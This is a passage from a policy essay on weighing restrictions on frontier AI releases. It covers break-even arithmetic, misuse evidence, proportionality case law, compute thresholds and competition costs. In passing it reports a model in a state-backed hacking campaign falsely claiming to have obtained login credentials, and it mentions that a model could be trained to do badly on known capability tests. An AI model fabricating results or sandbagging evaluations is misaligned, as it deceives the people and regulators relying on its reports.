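Leaving an effect unquantified can also distort an analysis, because the effect may then be ignored. When OMB was drafting the 2003 circular, critics complained that agencies had essentially ignored benefits they could not express in money. Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* objected to a line in the draft that told analysts not to use such benefits as "trump cards". With AI, the problem affects both the benefits and the costs of restriction. The catastrophe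 avoided, the research delayed and the rivals who never enter the market are all hard to price. Compliance costs are the easiest item to count and probably one of the smallest, so an analysis that uses only solid figures could end up being mostly about them.

Urgency is the usual reason for skipping this exercise. In its *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (February 2026), the environmental law charity ClientEarth objected to the idea that the Commission might stop preparing impact assessments in most cases, arguing that political pressure is not the same as political urgency. That is a fair warning for AI, where a new model arrives every few weeks and officials can always say they had no time, even though a one-page estimate takes only an afternoon.

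### The break-even calculation

Break-even analysis is the most useful tool when nobody can price or predict a harm well. The analyst works out how large a rule's benefit would have to be to justify its cost, rather than estimating the benefit itself, and then asks whether a benefit of that size is plausible. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) presents the method as a way for analysts to inform decisions that ultimately rest on political judgement.

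For a deployment restriction, let $p_0$ be the probability of the harm without the restriction and $p_1$ the probability with it, over the same period. Let $H$ be the cost of the harm if it happens. Restricting is worthwhile if

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times H > D + K + L$$

On the right, $D$ is the value of the benefits that users lose or receive late, $K$ the cost of compliance and administration, and $L$ the loss from weaker competition, which needs a method of its own. Dividing by $H$ gives the break-even risk reduction:

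$$p_0 - p_1 > \frac{D + K + L}{H}$$

In a hypothetical case, a government considers delaying a model's deployment to reduce the risk of an attack that would cost $500 billion. (American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so this is equivalent to about 38,000 deaths.) The delay would cost $2.5 billion: $2 billion in late benefits, $0.1 billion in compliance and $0.4 billion in lost competition. To break even, the delay has to cut the probability of the attack by at least half a percentage point ($2.5 billion / $500 billion = 0.005).

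Suppose officials believe that blocking the model would reduce the risk by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $5 billion, twice the cost of the restriction. But if 80 percent of the misuse would move to other models and succeed just as often there, the real reduction is only 0.2 points, worth $1 billion, which is less than the restriction costs. In this example, the cost exceeds the benefit once more than half of the misuse moves.

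Attackers who move may do worse with the substitute. If a share $s$ of the misuse moves and succeeds $q$ times as often as it would have with the restricted model, the reduction is

$$(1 - sq) \times \text{apparent reduction}$$

The table shows how much the answer depends on $q$ and $H$. All of its numbers are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Real reduction | Break-even | Worth restricting? |
|---|---|---|---|
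| No misuse moves | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| 80 percent moves and succeeds as often | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | No |
| 80 percent moves and succeeds half as often | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | Yes, barely |
| 80 percent moves and succeeds as often, but the harm costs $2 trillion | 0.2 points | 0.125 points | Yes |

This calculation can help people identify why they disagree about a restriction. If a critic says that open models make the order pointless and a supporter answers that the attack would be catastrophic, the critic is making a claim about $s$ and $q$, while the supporter is making one about $H$. Both claims can be true, in which case whether the restriction is justified depends on the result of the calculation.

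A restriction can raise $p_1$ as well as lower it. A model that finds flaws in software also helps the people who repair them. If a hospital's security staff lose access while attackers find a substitute, the restriction raises the probability of an attack, and the left-hand side of the inequality becomes negative.

### Evidence on cyber attacks

Developers and governments have good evidence that frontier models can hack, and much weaker evidence on how far any one restriction reduces hacking.

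In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73 percent of the hacking exercises the institute rated expert level. It also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

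The comparison with Opus 4.6 is the most useful one here because it comes closest to measuring marginal risk. An attacker with Opus 4.6 but not Mythos would have got about halfway through the network instead of about two thirds of the way. Whether that six-step difference matters depends on what the steps are, since an intruder who stops just short of the valuable data has achieved very little.

The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. So the test shows that Mythos could sometimes take over a weakly defended network once directed at one. It can't show how the model would do against a bank with a good security team, or how many people would attempt an attack, which the regulator needs to know to get from a success rate to $p_0$. Stronger models have followed, so the 73 percent should not be used to estimate what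 a new one can do.

Evidence from real attacks fills part of that gap. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude Code tool to target about thirty organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and said that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also made things up, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

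That is an account of actual misuse, which no simulation can provide. But a state-backed group has skilled staff and other tools, so it might have carried out the same intrusions more slowly without Claude. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the details, and it stands to gain from some of the rules that such reports support. The incident shows that a capable attacker found a frontier model worth using. Estimating $s$ would require information about what the group did after Anthropic closed its accounts.

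### Evidence on biological weapons

For biological weapons, researchers have run controlled experiments, which are the right way to measure marginal risk. They randomly assign volunteers to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare the results.

The best of these experiments is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them attempt tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group with only the internet. That is roughly four people versus five, a difference too small to be meaningful.

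The models may still have helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that slightly hinders novices and also with one that more than doubles their chances. The experiment is decent evidence that the mid-2025 models it tested could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist in one summer, but it can't establish the same for a model released in 2026.

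Tests of written planning have produced more alarming results than the laboratory trial. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for its 2025 system card, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25 percent on average, and those with the model scored 63 percent. The groups were small, the company graded its own product, and having a plan is far from having a weapon. Still, the two studies together suggest that models help people more with planning than with carrying out the plan. If so, a restriction would matter most for people who have laboratory skills but lack a plan, a group the laboratory trial did not study.

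To apply the inequality to such results, a regulator has to supply numbers that no experiment measured. Suppose, as another hypothetical, that there is a 2 percent chance each year that a group of novices makes a serious attempt, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds without AI. The yearly risk is then 0.1 percent. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, the risk rises to 0.14 percent, and blocking the model would lower it by at most 0.04 percentage points. With the same $2.5 billion in costs and a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, the break-even reduction is 0.025 points, so the restriction passes. It fails at the low end of the range, where the model hinders novices, or if 80 percent of the misuse moves to an equally good substitute. The result depends as much on the 2 percent, which is a guess, as on the trial.

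### Precaution and its critics

When the numbers are this poor, supporters of restriction often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its moderate form, the principle allows a government to act against serious or irreversible harm before scientists are certain of the danger. Stronger forms require the developer to prove a product is safe. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable" that regulators can apply in varying degrees, and calls it potentially useful where the stakes are high and the hazard is uncertain.

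The argument for precaution in AI is that regulators can't rely on accidents to learn about the risks. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes, but if the first AI accident is a pandemic, a regulator who waits for a record of accidents will act too late. Users lose some benefit when a model is released three months late, but they still get the model.

Critics reply that the principle makes officials too fearful and holds back innovation. Reins and Ala-Lahti, in *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law*, trace how this complaint led to a rival "innovation principle", which the Commission has since included in its own guidance. A deeper objection is that restriction has its own risks, such as a hospital network left unrepaired or a drug that arrives late, so a principle that forbids uncertain dangers would forbid both the release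 and the ban. Supporters of the moderate form can accept this, since it only permits action, but it then gives no guidance on when to act, and the regulator must still compare risks.

*Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* concludes that judicial review can hardly do justice to the precautionary principle in European risk law, and that the responsibility stays with regulators and legislators. Britain tries to scrutinize precautionary rules before they reach the courts. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Using the precautionary principle* (2020) tells departments which factors the committee will look for when they justify a rule as precautionary, and departments must still provide evidence.

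Catastrophic harms with poorly known probabilities are the hardest case for both sides. Nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance for an event that has never happened. Suppose the analyst thinks that an attack would probably cost $10 billion, with a 1 percent chance that it becomes a $50 trillion catastrophe. The average cost is then about $510 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent. If the right figure is 0.1 percent, the average falls to about $60 billion and the break-even in the earlier example rises from about 0.5 points to more than 4.

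The size of a harm does not show that a restriction makes it less likely, so a supporter who relies on a tiny probability of an enormous harm has to give some other reason to believe that it does, such as a tested mechanism. Without this requirement, a large enough $H$ seems to justify any restriction. If the harm costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, a $2.5 billion restriction pays for itself by lowering the probability of the harm by 1 in 40,000. But a change that small could just as well be an increase, for example if the restriction sends customers to a less careful developer.

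The best argument for precaution does not depend on any special principle. Suppose officials see a 10 percent chance that a model would add 2 percentage points to the risk of the $500 billion attack, and a 90 percent chance that it would add nothing. They should release it, because releasing it has an expected cost of $1 billion and blocking it costs $2.5 billion. Now suppose that a month of testing would cost $0.2 billion and show whether the model adds to the risk. Officials would then block it only if it proved dangerous, which has a 10 percent chance and so adds an expected $0.25 billion. Testing first has a total expected cost of $0.45 billion, less than either releasing or blocking the model without testing.

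Delaying a release for testing helps only if the tests can resolve the question and officials act on the results. A delay without tests has only drawbacks. Waiting also helps more when the release would be hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if trouble appears, so releasing it early is less risky. A month of testing is worth much more before a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can collect the copies afterward.

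## Check that the restriction fits the harm

A restriction can do more good than harm and still be the wrong one, because a milder measure might give nearly the same protection with far fewer drawbacks. A restriction can also apply to the wrong models. Courts have dealt with both problems for decades, in cases about liqueur, melons and coffins, and their tests work reasonably well for AI.

### Proportionality in European law

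The EU's Court of Justice judges a restriction in three steps. It checks whether the measure helps achieve its stated aim (suitability), whether a less restrictive measure would achieve that aim equally well (necessity), and whether the burden is excessive for what the measure achieves (proportionality in the strict sense).

In the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* case, a German importer wanted to sell a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 percent alcohol, but German law set a minimum of 25 percent for such drinks. The German government argued that weak liqueurs would accustom people to alcohol. The European Court of Justice replied that Germans could already buy many other weak drinks and often diluted strong ones, so keeping this one out would hardly help. The government also argued that the minimum protected buyers from producers who saved money by using less alcohol. The Court held that a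 label stating the strength would protect buyers without keeping the liqueur off the market.

The Court is more lenient towards the EU's own legislature. In 1990 it upheld an EU ban on growth hormones for livestock, although the drug companies' side argued that there was no scientific evidence of danger. The judges checked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate. Eight years later the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that the EU had broken a food safety agreement by not basing the ban on a proper risk assessment. A restriction can pass or fail depending on how much evidence the judges demand.

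The EU Services Directive of 2006 lets a member state require advance authorisation for a service only if the scheme does not discriminate, serves an overriding public interest and does something that a milder measure could not, in particular because inspection afterwards would come too late. For AI, the last condition is easier to meet for an open-weight model than for one that the developer can still withdraw from its own servers.

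The directive also bars authorities from making approval depend on proof of market demand and, generally, from letting competitors take part in deciding an individual application. Both practices appeared in the certificate hearings, and both rules would have helped Munie, the Missouri mover. The directive binds national governments, so it does not limit the EU's own AI Act, but its conditions are a good checklist for any licence.

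### Trade rules and American law

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids product rules that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, such as national security or human safety. WTO judges consider how bad it would be if the objective went unfulfilled. They normally expect the complaining country to name a milder measure that is reasonably available. This is sensible because a critic can always imagine a milder measure that isn't reasonably available.

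Fit also depends on what a rule leaves out. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes to discourage young people from smoking, but exempted menthol. Indonesia, the main source of clove cigarettes, complained to the WTO. A panel rejected its claim that the ban was stricter than necessary, but Indonesia won on the exemption, because nearly all menthol cigarettes sold in America were made domestically and menthol attracts young smokers in much the same way as clove. An AI rule that restricted foreign models and exempted equally capable domestic ones would be open to the same objection. The trade agreement in that case covers only goods, so a model that customers use over the internet would probably fall under the WTO's separate rules on services.

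The US Constitution limits what a state can do to interstate commerce. If a law openly discriminates against outsiders, the state has to show that no reasonable non-discriminatory alternative would serve its purpose. If the law treats everyone alike, courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. In that case, Arizona had told a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know the high-quality melons came from Arizona. The grower already had a packing plant 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on another. The Supreme Court ruled that a better reputation for Arizona melons did not justify the expense.

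The balancing test is relevant to AI because state laws reach far beyond the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models people there can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. A duty to publish a report would probably pass the test because the burden is small. A state order that in practice kept a model off the whole American market would be much harder to defend. But the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws on this ground in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. The limits on interstate burdens do not apply to the federal government.

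Courts review most economic rules only under the "rational basis" test, which requires a rational connection to some legitimate purpose. Under the Tenth Circuit's *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the challenger has to disprove every conceivable justification, including ones the legislature never considered. The state needs no evidence, and its law can be imprecise or even fail to work. The court defended this leniency by arguing that judges who looked closely at every state action would paralyse the states and replace the states' idea of the public good with their own. Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence that an AI rule fits the harm.

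### The casket cases

*Powers* was one of three federal appeals in which independent sellers challenged state laws that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. Because caskets are simple products, these cases are the clearest example of judges testing a safety reason and finding almost no support for it.

In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), a clergyman and other casket sellers challenged a Tennessee law that required them to get a licence. They did not arrange funerals or handle bodies, but they would have had to spend two years and thousands of dollars on training and embalm 25 bodies. The state said that the law protected public health and consumers. The Sixth Circuit found that the caskets sold by funeral directors differed from the independents' only in price, and wrote that the state's explanation came close to having the force of "a five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish". *Sixth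 Circuit Decision Puts Another Nail in Coffin Of State-Imposed Casket Monopolies* (Kramer, 2002) gives a local example of an oak casket that cost $3,350 at funeral homes and $2,249 at an independent shop. Kramer's organisation, the Institute for Justice, represented the sellers, so it had a reason to pick a striking example.

The monks of St. Joseph Abbey in Louisiana had lost their timber income to Hurricane Katrina and wanted to sell plain wooden caskets for $1,500 or $2,000. According to the Fifth Circuit's *St. Joseph Abbey, et al v. Paul Castille, et al* (2013), the law required them to build embalming facilities and a parlour for thirty people, and to employ a full-time funeral director. The state board, on which the funeral trade held eight of the nine seats, said these requirements protected consumers and public health.

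The facts did not support either reason, and the court struck the restriction down. Louisiana did not require anybody to be buried in a casket, had no rules on how to build one, and let residents make their own or order one online from another state. If an unsuitable casket were dangerous, all of this would have been dangerous too. Funeral directors' required training did not cover caskets. Wherever customers bought a casket, they already paid a funeral home $3,000 to $4,000 for services that included advice on choosing one. Louisiana also had a general law against deceptive selling, and the Federal Trade Commission had found no significant evidence that independent sellers harmed consumers.

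Oklahoma's law had the same faults. Less than 5 percent of the required training was relevant to selling caskets, and anybody could sell urns or gravestones without a licence. The Tenth Circuit upheld the law anyway, holding that protecting a local industry from competition is itself a legitimate purpose. The court accepted that the licence might be wasteful but told the sellers to take that complaint to the voters. By then, a bill to help sellers like them had stalled in the state legislature three times.

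The Fifth Circuit read the precedents differently. It accepted that a state may favour an industry when this also serves the public, but held that doing so without any public benefit is just a transfer of wealth. The Supreme Court had, for instance, let Oklahoma require a prescription before an optician replaced a lens, since some customers might benefit from seeing a doctor. *Casket Protectionism* (Foxx, 2018) adds that glasses are a medical product for living people, so the health reason was at least plausible. The Fifth Circuit's reading seems better. Judge Tymkovich also rejected the idea that protecting an industry is enough. He voted for Oklahoma in *Powers* because the state's board had used the law against abusive funeral directors, so the law gave consumers at least a little protection.

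The price evidence is less one-sided than the sellers claimed. The Tenth Circuit noted that funeral homes often raise their compulsory fees when they lose casket sales, so a cheaper casket may not mean a cheaper funeral. This weakens the case that the licences cost consumers money, but it isn't evidence that a parlour for thirty people makes a casket safer.

The same kinds of facts would show that an AI rule fits poorly. Suppose a state let only companies with their own data centres sell access to frontier models, and said this would prevent cyber attacks. If the rule did not require sellers to check their customers or watch for misuse, and residents could buy the same model from another state, the safety justification would be as empty as Louisiana's.

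### The AI thresholds now in law

Legislators who set an AI threshold choose something they can check and hope that it goes together with the hazard. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, a standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and $D$ the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

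More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts. A law based on compute can therefore impose duties before there is a finished model to test.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations falls into this category by default, because the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With that notice, it can argue that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria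 such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

The example above, at $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, would be over the European threshold but under the American ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and impose more duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that this year's amendment replaced New York's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison doesn't mention this condition, so a developer near the threshold should check the statute itself.

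| Law | Main duties on the largest developers | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Not by refusing approval in advance, but the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, report incidents | No |
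| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Disclosure and incident reports similar to California's | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Disclosure and incident reports, plus a yearly independent audit | No |

Of the three American state laws, Illinois's comes closest to controlling releases. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a developer has to publish its transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. But no official has to approve the report, so a company could disclose an alarming test result and release the model the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the other two states' laws.

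The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law follows California's disclosure model and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The duties could still grow, because the law gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

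### Hazards missed and harmless models caught

A compute threshold misses models that are dangerous for reasons other than size. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, which in the company's own tests roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Reasoning models also do better when they get more computing time to work on a question, which training compute does not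 include.

A fixed compute threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed $10^{26}$ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Many of those 200 will be far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models above $10^{26}$ are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, and a threshold chosen that way needs regular updating.

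Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, and the preamble to the EU AI Act counts the compute used to produce that text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the American definition as including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not mentioning synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They warn that developers could exploit these ambiguities to stay just below a threshold, and that regulators might then have to audit training practices without making anyone safer.

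Revenue is much easier to verify, but it has little to do with danger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and that harm is just as bad when the developer is small. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product would escape the heavier duties even if it had the most dangerous model in the world. A revenue test also exempts some of the companies that lawsuits restrain least because they have little to lose. The usual reason for the exemption, that small firms can't afford to comply, concerns competition.

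A capability trigger fits best in principle because it measures what people fear. For example, a regulator could set it at the ability to break into a realistic simulation of a hospital network without help. But the result depends on the tools and computing time that testers give the model, and a developer might train the model to do badly on a known test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A capability trigger also needs a separate rule for which models must be tested, since testing every student project would be excessive.

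Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers, identified by something like yearly spending on AI research or computing. This would cover small but capable models from large companies, as well as risks that a restriction on deployment cannot address because they arise before release, such as an employee sabotaging an internal system. But it would miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a model or removed the safeguards from someone else's open model.

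| Trigger | Hazards it misses | Harmless models it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient models, and models that improve with more computing time in use | Large models that have fallen behind the frontier |
| Developer's revenue | Dangerous models from companies with few sales | Safe models from profitable companies, if no other test applies |
| Tested capability | Abilities that the test doesn't cover or the model conceals | Models with the ability but safeguards that prevent its misuse |
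| Developer's AI spending | Small teams with cheap methods, and modified open models | Minor products of large developers |

How much these errors matter depends on what the rule imposes once its trigger is met. Suppose 30 models exceed a compute threshold and three of them are dangerous. A rule that blocked all 30 would stop 27 harmless models along with the three dangerous ones. A rule that made all 30 take a $2 million test would cost $60 million, and officials could then block only the dangerous three, provided the test worked. It is therefore reasonable to use compute, revenue and spending to decide whom to examine, but not to decide whether to block a particular model, because an official who knows that a company spends $10 billion a year on research still doesn't know whether its latest model can attack a hospital.

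### Milder alternatives to a ban

Before banning a model, an official should be able to say why each milder measure would fail. Disclosure is usually the mildest. A published report on dangerous capabilities lets customers, researchers and other authorities respond, and an independent audit makes the report more believable. Disclosure suits cases where the harm is still uncertain, or where hospitals can protect themselves once they know what the model can do, but it won't stop a criminal from using the model.

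Safeguards on particular uses fit the harm more closely. The developer can block requests for working attack code, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and check the identity of customers who want security tools, while everyone else can still use the model to write letters or fix spreadsheets. Attackers may disguise their requests, and the filters will also block some people who defend hospitals from cyberattacks. Officials can measure the first problem by comparing how often skilled testers' attacks succeed with the safeguards on and with them off.

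Gated access fits a model that is particularly good at finding software flaws, because the companies that maintain the software can repair it before attackers get the same help. Whether the restriction fits also depends on who gets access. If the aim is to protect hospitals, the list should include their security staff and suppliers, but not a bank that wants to write marketing copy faster. An official who can't explain the list in terms of the harm is probably favoring certain companies, even if unintentionally.

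A time-limited delay needs a specific task to be completed during it, such as a test or repairs, and an end date that officials can extend only by giving new reasons. A month's delay for everyone can be less of a burden than a year of gated access, so how these measures rank depends on how long each lasts.

The break-even calculation can also compare a restriction with a milder one. Suppose a year's ban would cut the probability of the same $500 billion attack by 0.6 percentage points at a cost of $2.5 billion. That reduction is worth $3 billion, so the ban is better than doing nothing. But if gated access would cut the probability by 0.5 points at a cost of $0.8 billion, the ban would add only $0.5 billion of protection for an extra $1.7 billion, so gated access would be the better choice.

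The ban in the example could pass the necessity test. Gated access is slightly less effective, so an official can truthfully claim that only the ban achieves the full reduction. Officials can also define the aim so that only a ban meets it. If the aim is to prevent all misuse, no filter or customer list will be enough. Proportionality in the strict sense addresses this problem because it requires the official to justify the last tenth of a percentage point separately.

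The milder measures are weakest when a developer wants to publish the parameters of a model that adds a large risk. Once the parameters are public, users can remove filters and the developer can't restrict the model to approved customers. A delay helps only if people can repair defences in time. Even in this case, the official can forbid publication but let the developer offer the model from its own servers, with safeguards. A complete ban fits only if offering the model that way would also be too dangerous.

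## Measure what the rule does to competition

In the break-even calculation, $L$ is the loss from weaker competition. A company that leaves the market because its model failed a sound test loses money, but the rule has worked as intended. The rule harms competition only if customers end up with higher prices, less choice or slower improvement.

Suppose customers spend $20 billion a year on a certain kind of model, and a rule raises the price by 5 percent and cuts purchases by 5 percent. The customers who keep buying pay about $950 million more. Any part of that beyond the sellers' own compliance costs is a gain to the sellers. It counts as an incumbent advantage but doesn't belong in $L$, because society as a whole hasn't lost it. $L$ should include the value of the lost purchases minus what it would have cost to supply them. If the old price was close to the cost of serving one more customer,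 that loss is about $25 million a year. If half of the old price was profit, it is about $525 million. Neither figure includes slower improvement, which probably matters most for AI and is the hardest part to estimate.

### The OECD's four groups of questions

A competition assessment is a structured check of how a proposed rule would affect entry and rivalry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes a method for officials with no training in economics. Officials use the checklist in its *Competition Assessment Principles* (2010) to see whether a rule limits the number or range of suppliers, their ability to compete, their incentive to compete, or the choices and information of customers. If it does any of these, they should look more closely but needn't drop the rule. The OECD thinks most regulations pose no significant risk to competition.

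Under one hypothetical rule, an approved laboratory must test every new frontier model. The developer pays for the test and must wait for the result, usually for 60 days. Models already on sale are exempt.

The rule limits the number of suppliers. It requires developers to get permission before release, and the checklist includes rigorous product testing as a cost that discourages entry. The testing money is also a sunk cost, because the developer can't recover it if the model fails. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) uses drug trials as its example.

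Officials can often reduce this burden without giving up the test. Mexico required inspectors to check every imported lot of meat, and the OECD recommended checking a sample instead, with more checks for exporters that had broken the rules. An AI regulator could test every major new model but only some of the minor updates. In Portugal, port authorities required each towing company to have a minimum number of its own tugboats, although several companies could have shared them. A rule that made every AI developer build its own biology laboratory would have the same fault.

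In the second group of questions, officials ask whether the rule raises some firms' costs more than others' or sets a standard higher than some well-informed customers would choose. The customer test is suitable for bottled water or hotel rooms, but it works badly for frontier models because the people harmed are often not the customers. For these models, officials should compare the standard with the harm rather than with what buyers want.

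If developers run the testing laboratory themselves, the largest can write standards that suit their own products. Publishing a calendar of pending tests can also cause trouble, because each developer would learn when its rivals plan to launch. Customers and researchers need the safety results but have much less use for the calendar.

The rule might help competition in the last area, buyers' choices and information. A hospital that can compare test results for five models may feel safer buying from an unknown company. But if the hospital also had to get its own software reapproved whenever it changed models, switching would become expensive and the current supplier could charge more.

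After the checklist, officials have to consider how hard it already is to enter the market. The OECD argues that a new restriction does more damage where barriers are high. For a developer that spends $1 billion on training, a $10 million test adds only 1% to that cost. But few companies can spend that much, so losing even one matters a lot for competition.

### Fixed costs and the step at a threshold

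Suppose complying with a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with the rule applying only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
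| $501 million | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| $500 million | 2 percent | Nothing |
| $50 million | 20 percent | Nothing |

The threshold relieves the smallest firm completely, which answers the most common complaint about these rules. It also creates a step. A firm that grows from $500 million to $501 million suddenly owes $10 million. If it keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, the extra $1 million of sales earns it $100,000. In general, with a threshold $T$, a fixed cost $F$ and a profit margin $m$, crossing pays only if the firm expects revenue $R$ of more than

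$$T + \frac{F}{m}$$

which is $600 million in this case. A firm that expects to reach $550 million would make more money by staying at $500 million. French labour law adds duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, and an unusual number of French firms stop just short of that.

Medium-sized challengers are the most exposed to a threshold, and they are often the firms closest to threatening the incumbents. A developer that is growing fast will pass through the range quickly and may not care. To avoid a sudden jump in cost at the threshold, a regulator could charge a fee of 0.1 percent on revenue above $500 million. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would pay $9.5 million and one with $501 million would pay $1,000, but somebody else would have to cover most of the cost of the smaller firm's test.

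Estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws vary widely, partly because people count different things. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the rules for high-risk systems would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to at most 8.5 percent of the system's value. High-risk systems here are applications in sensitive areas such as hiring, so the estimate does not cover frontier models.

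The think tank CEPS led the study behind those figures. It estimated that building a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation takes money from large technology companies, then claimed that the Act could cost a small firm up to €400,000 and would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that this misread their study, because many firms already have a quality system and only a small share of AI products would count as high-risk. Both sides used the same cost data, so a reader of such an estimate should check how many firms it assumes will start from scratch.

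The cost of a pre-release test to a frontier developer depends mostly on the kind of test. Automated tests are fairly cheap. Researchers at Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 in 2025 on 21,730 test runs across nine models. A controlled laboratory trial with human volunteers, like the one Hong and colleagues ran, costs far more, and a security team that attacks the model for weeks may too. The $10 million in the table is therefore possible for a demanding rule but much too high for a modest one.

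### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a rule that makes its own operations dearer, as long as its rivals' costs rise more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs in a 1983 paper. If a firm sells $q$ units and loses no customers, its profit changes by

$$\Delta \pi \approx q \, (\Delta p - \Delta c)$$

where $\Delta p$ is the rise in the market price and $\Delta c$ the rise in its own cost per unit.

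Suppose a leading developer sells a billion units of AI service a year. A new rule on checking customers costs it 2 cents a unit and costs smaller rivals 10 cents, because the leader already has good software for the job. The rivals raise their prices, and the market price goes up by 6 cents. The leader earns an extra 4 cents on each unit, or $40 million a year, and can truthfully tell the legislature that the rule increased its costs.

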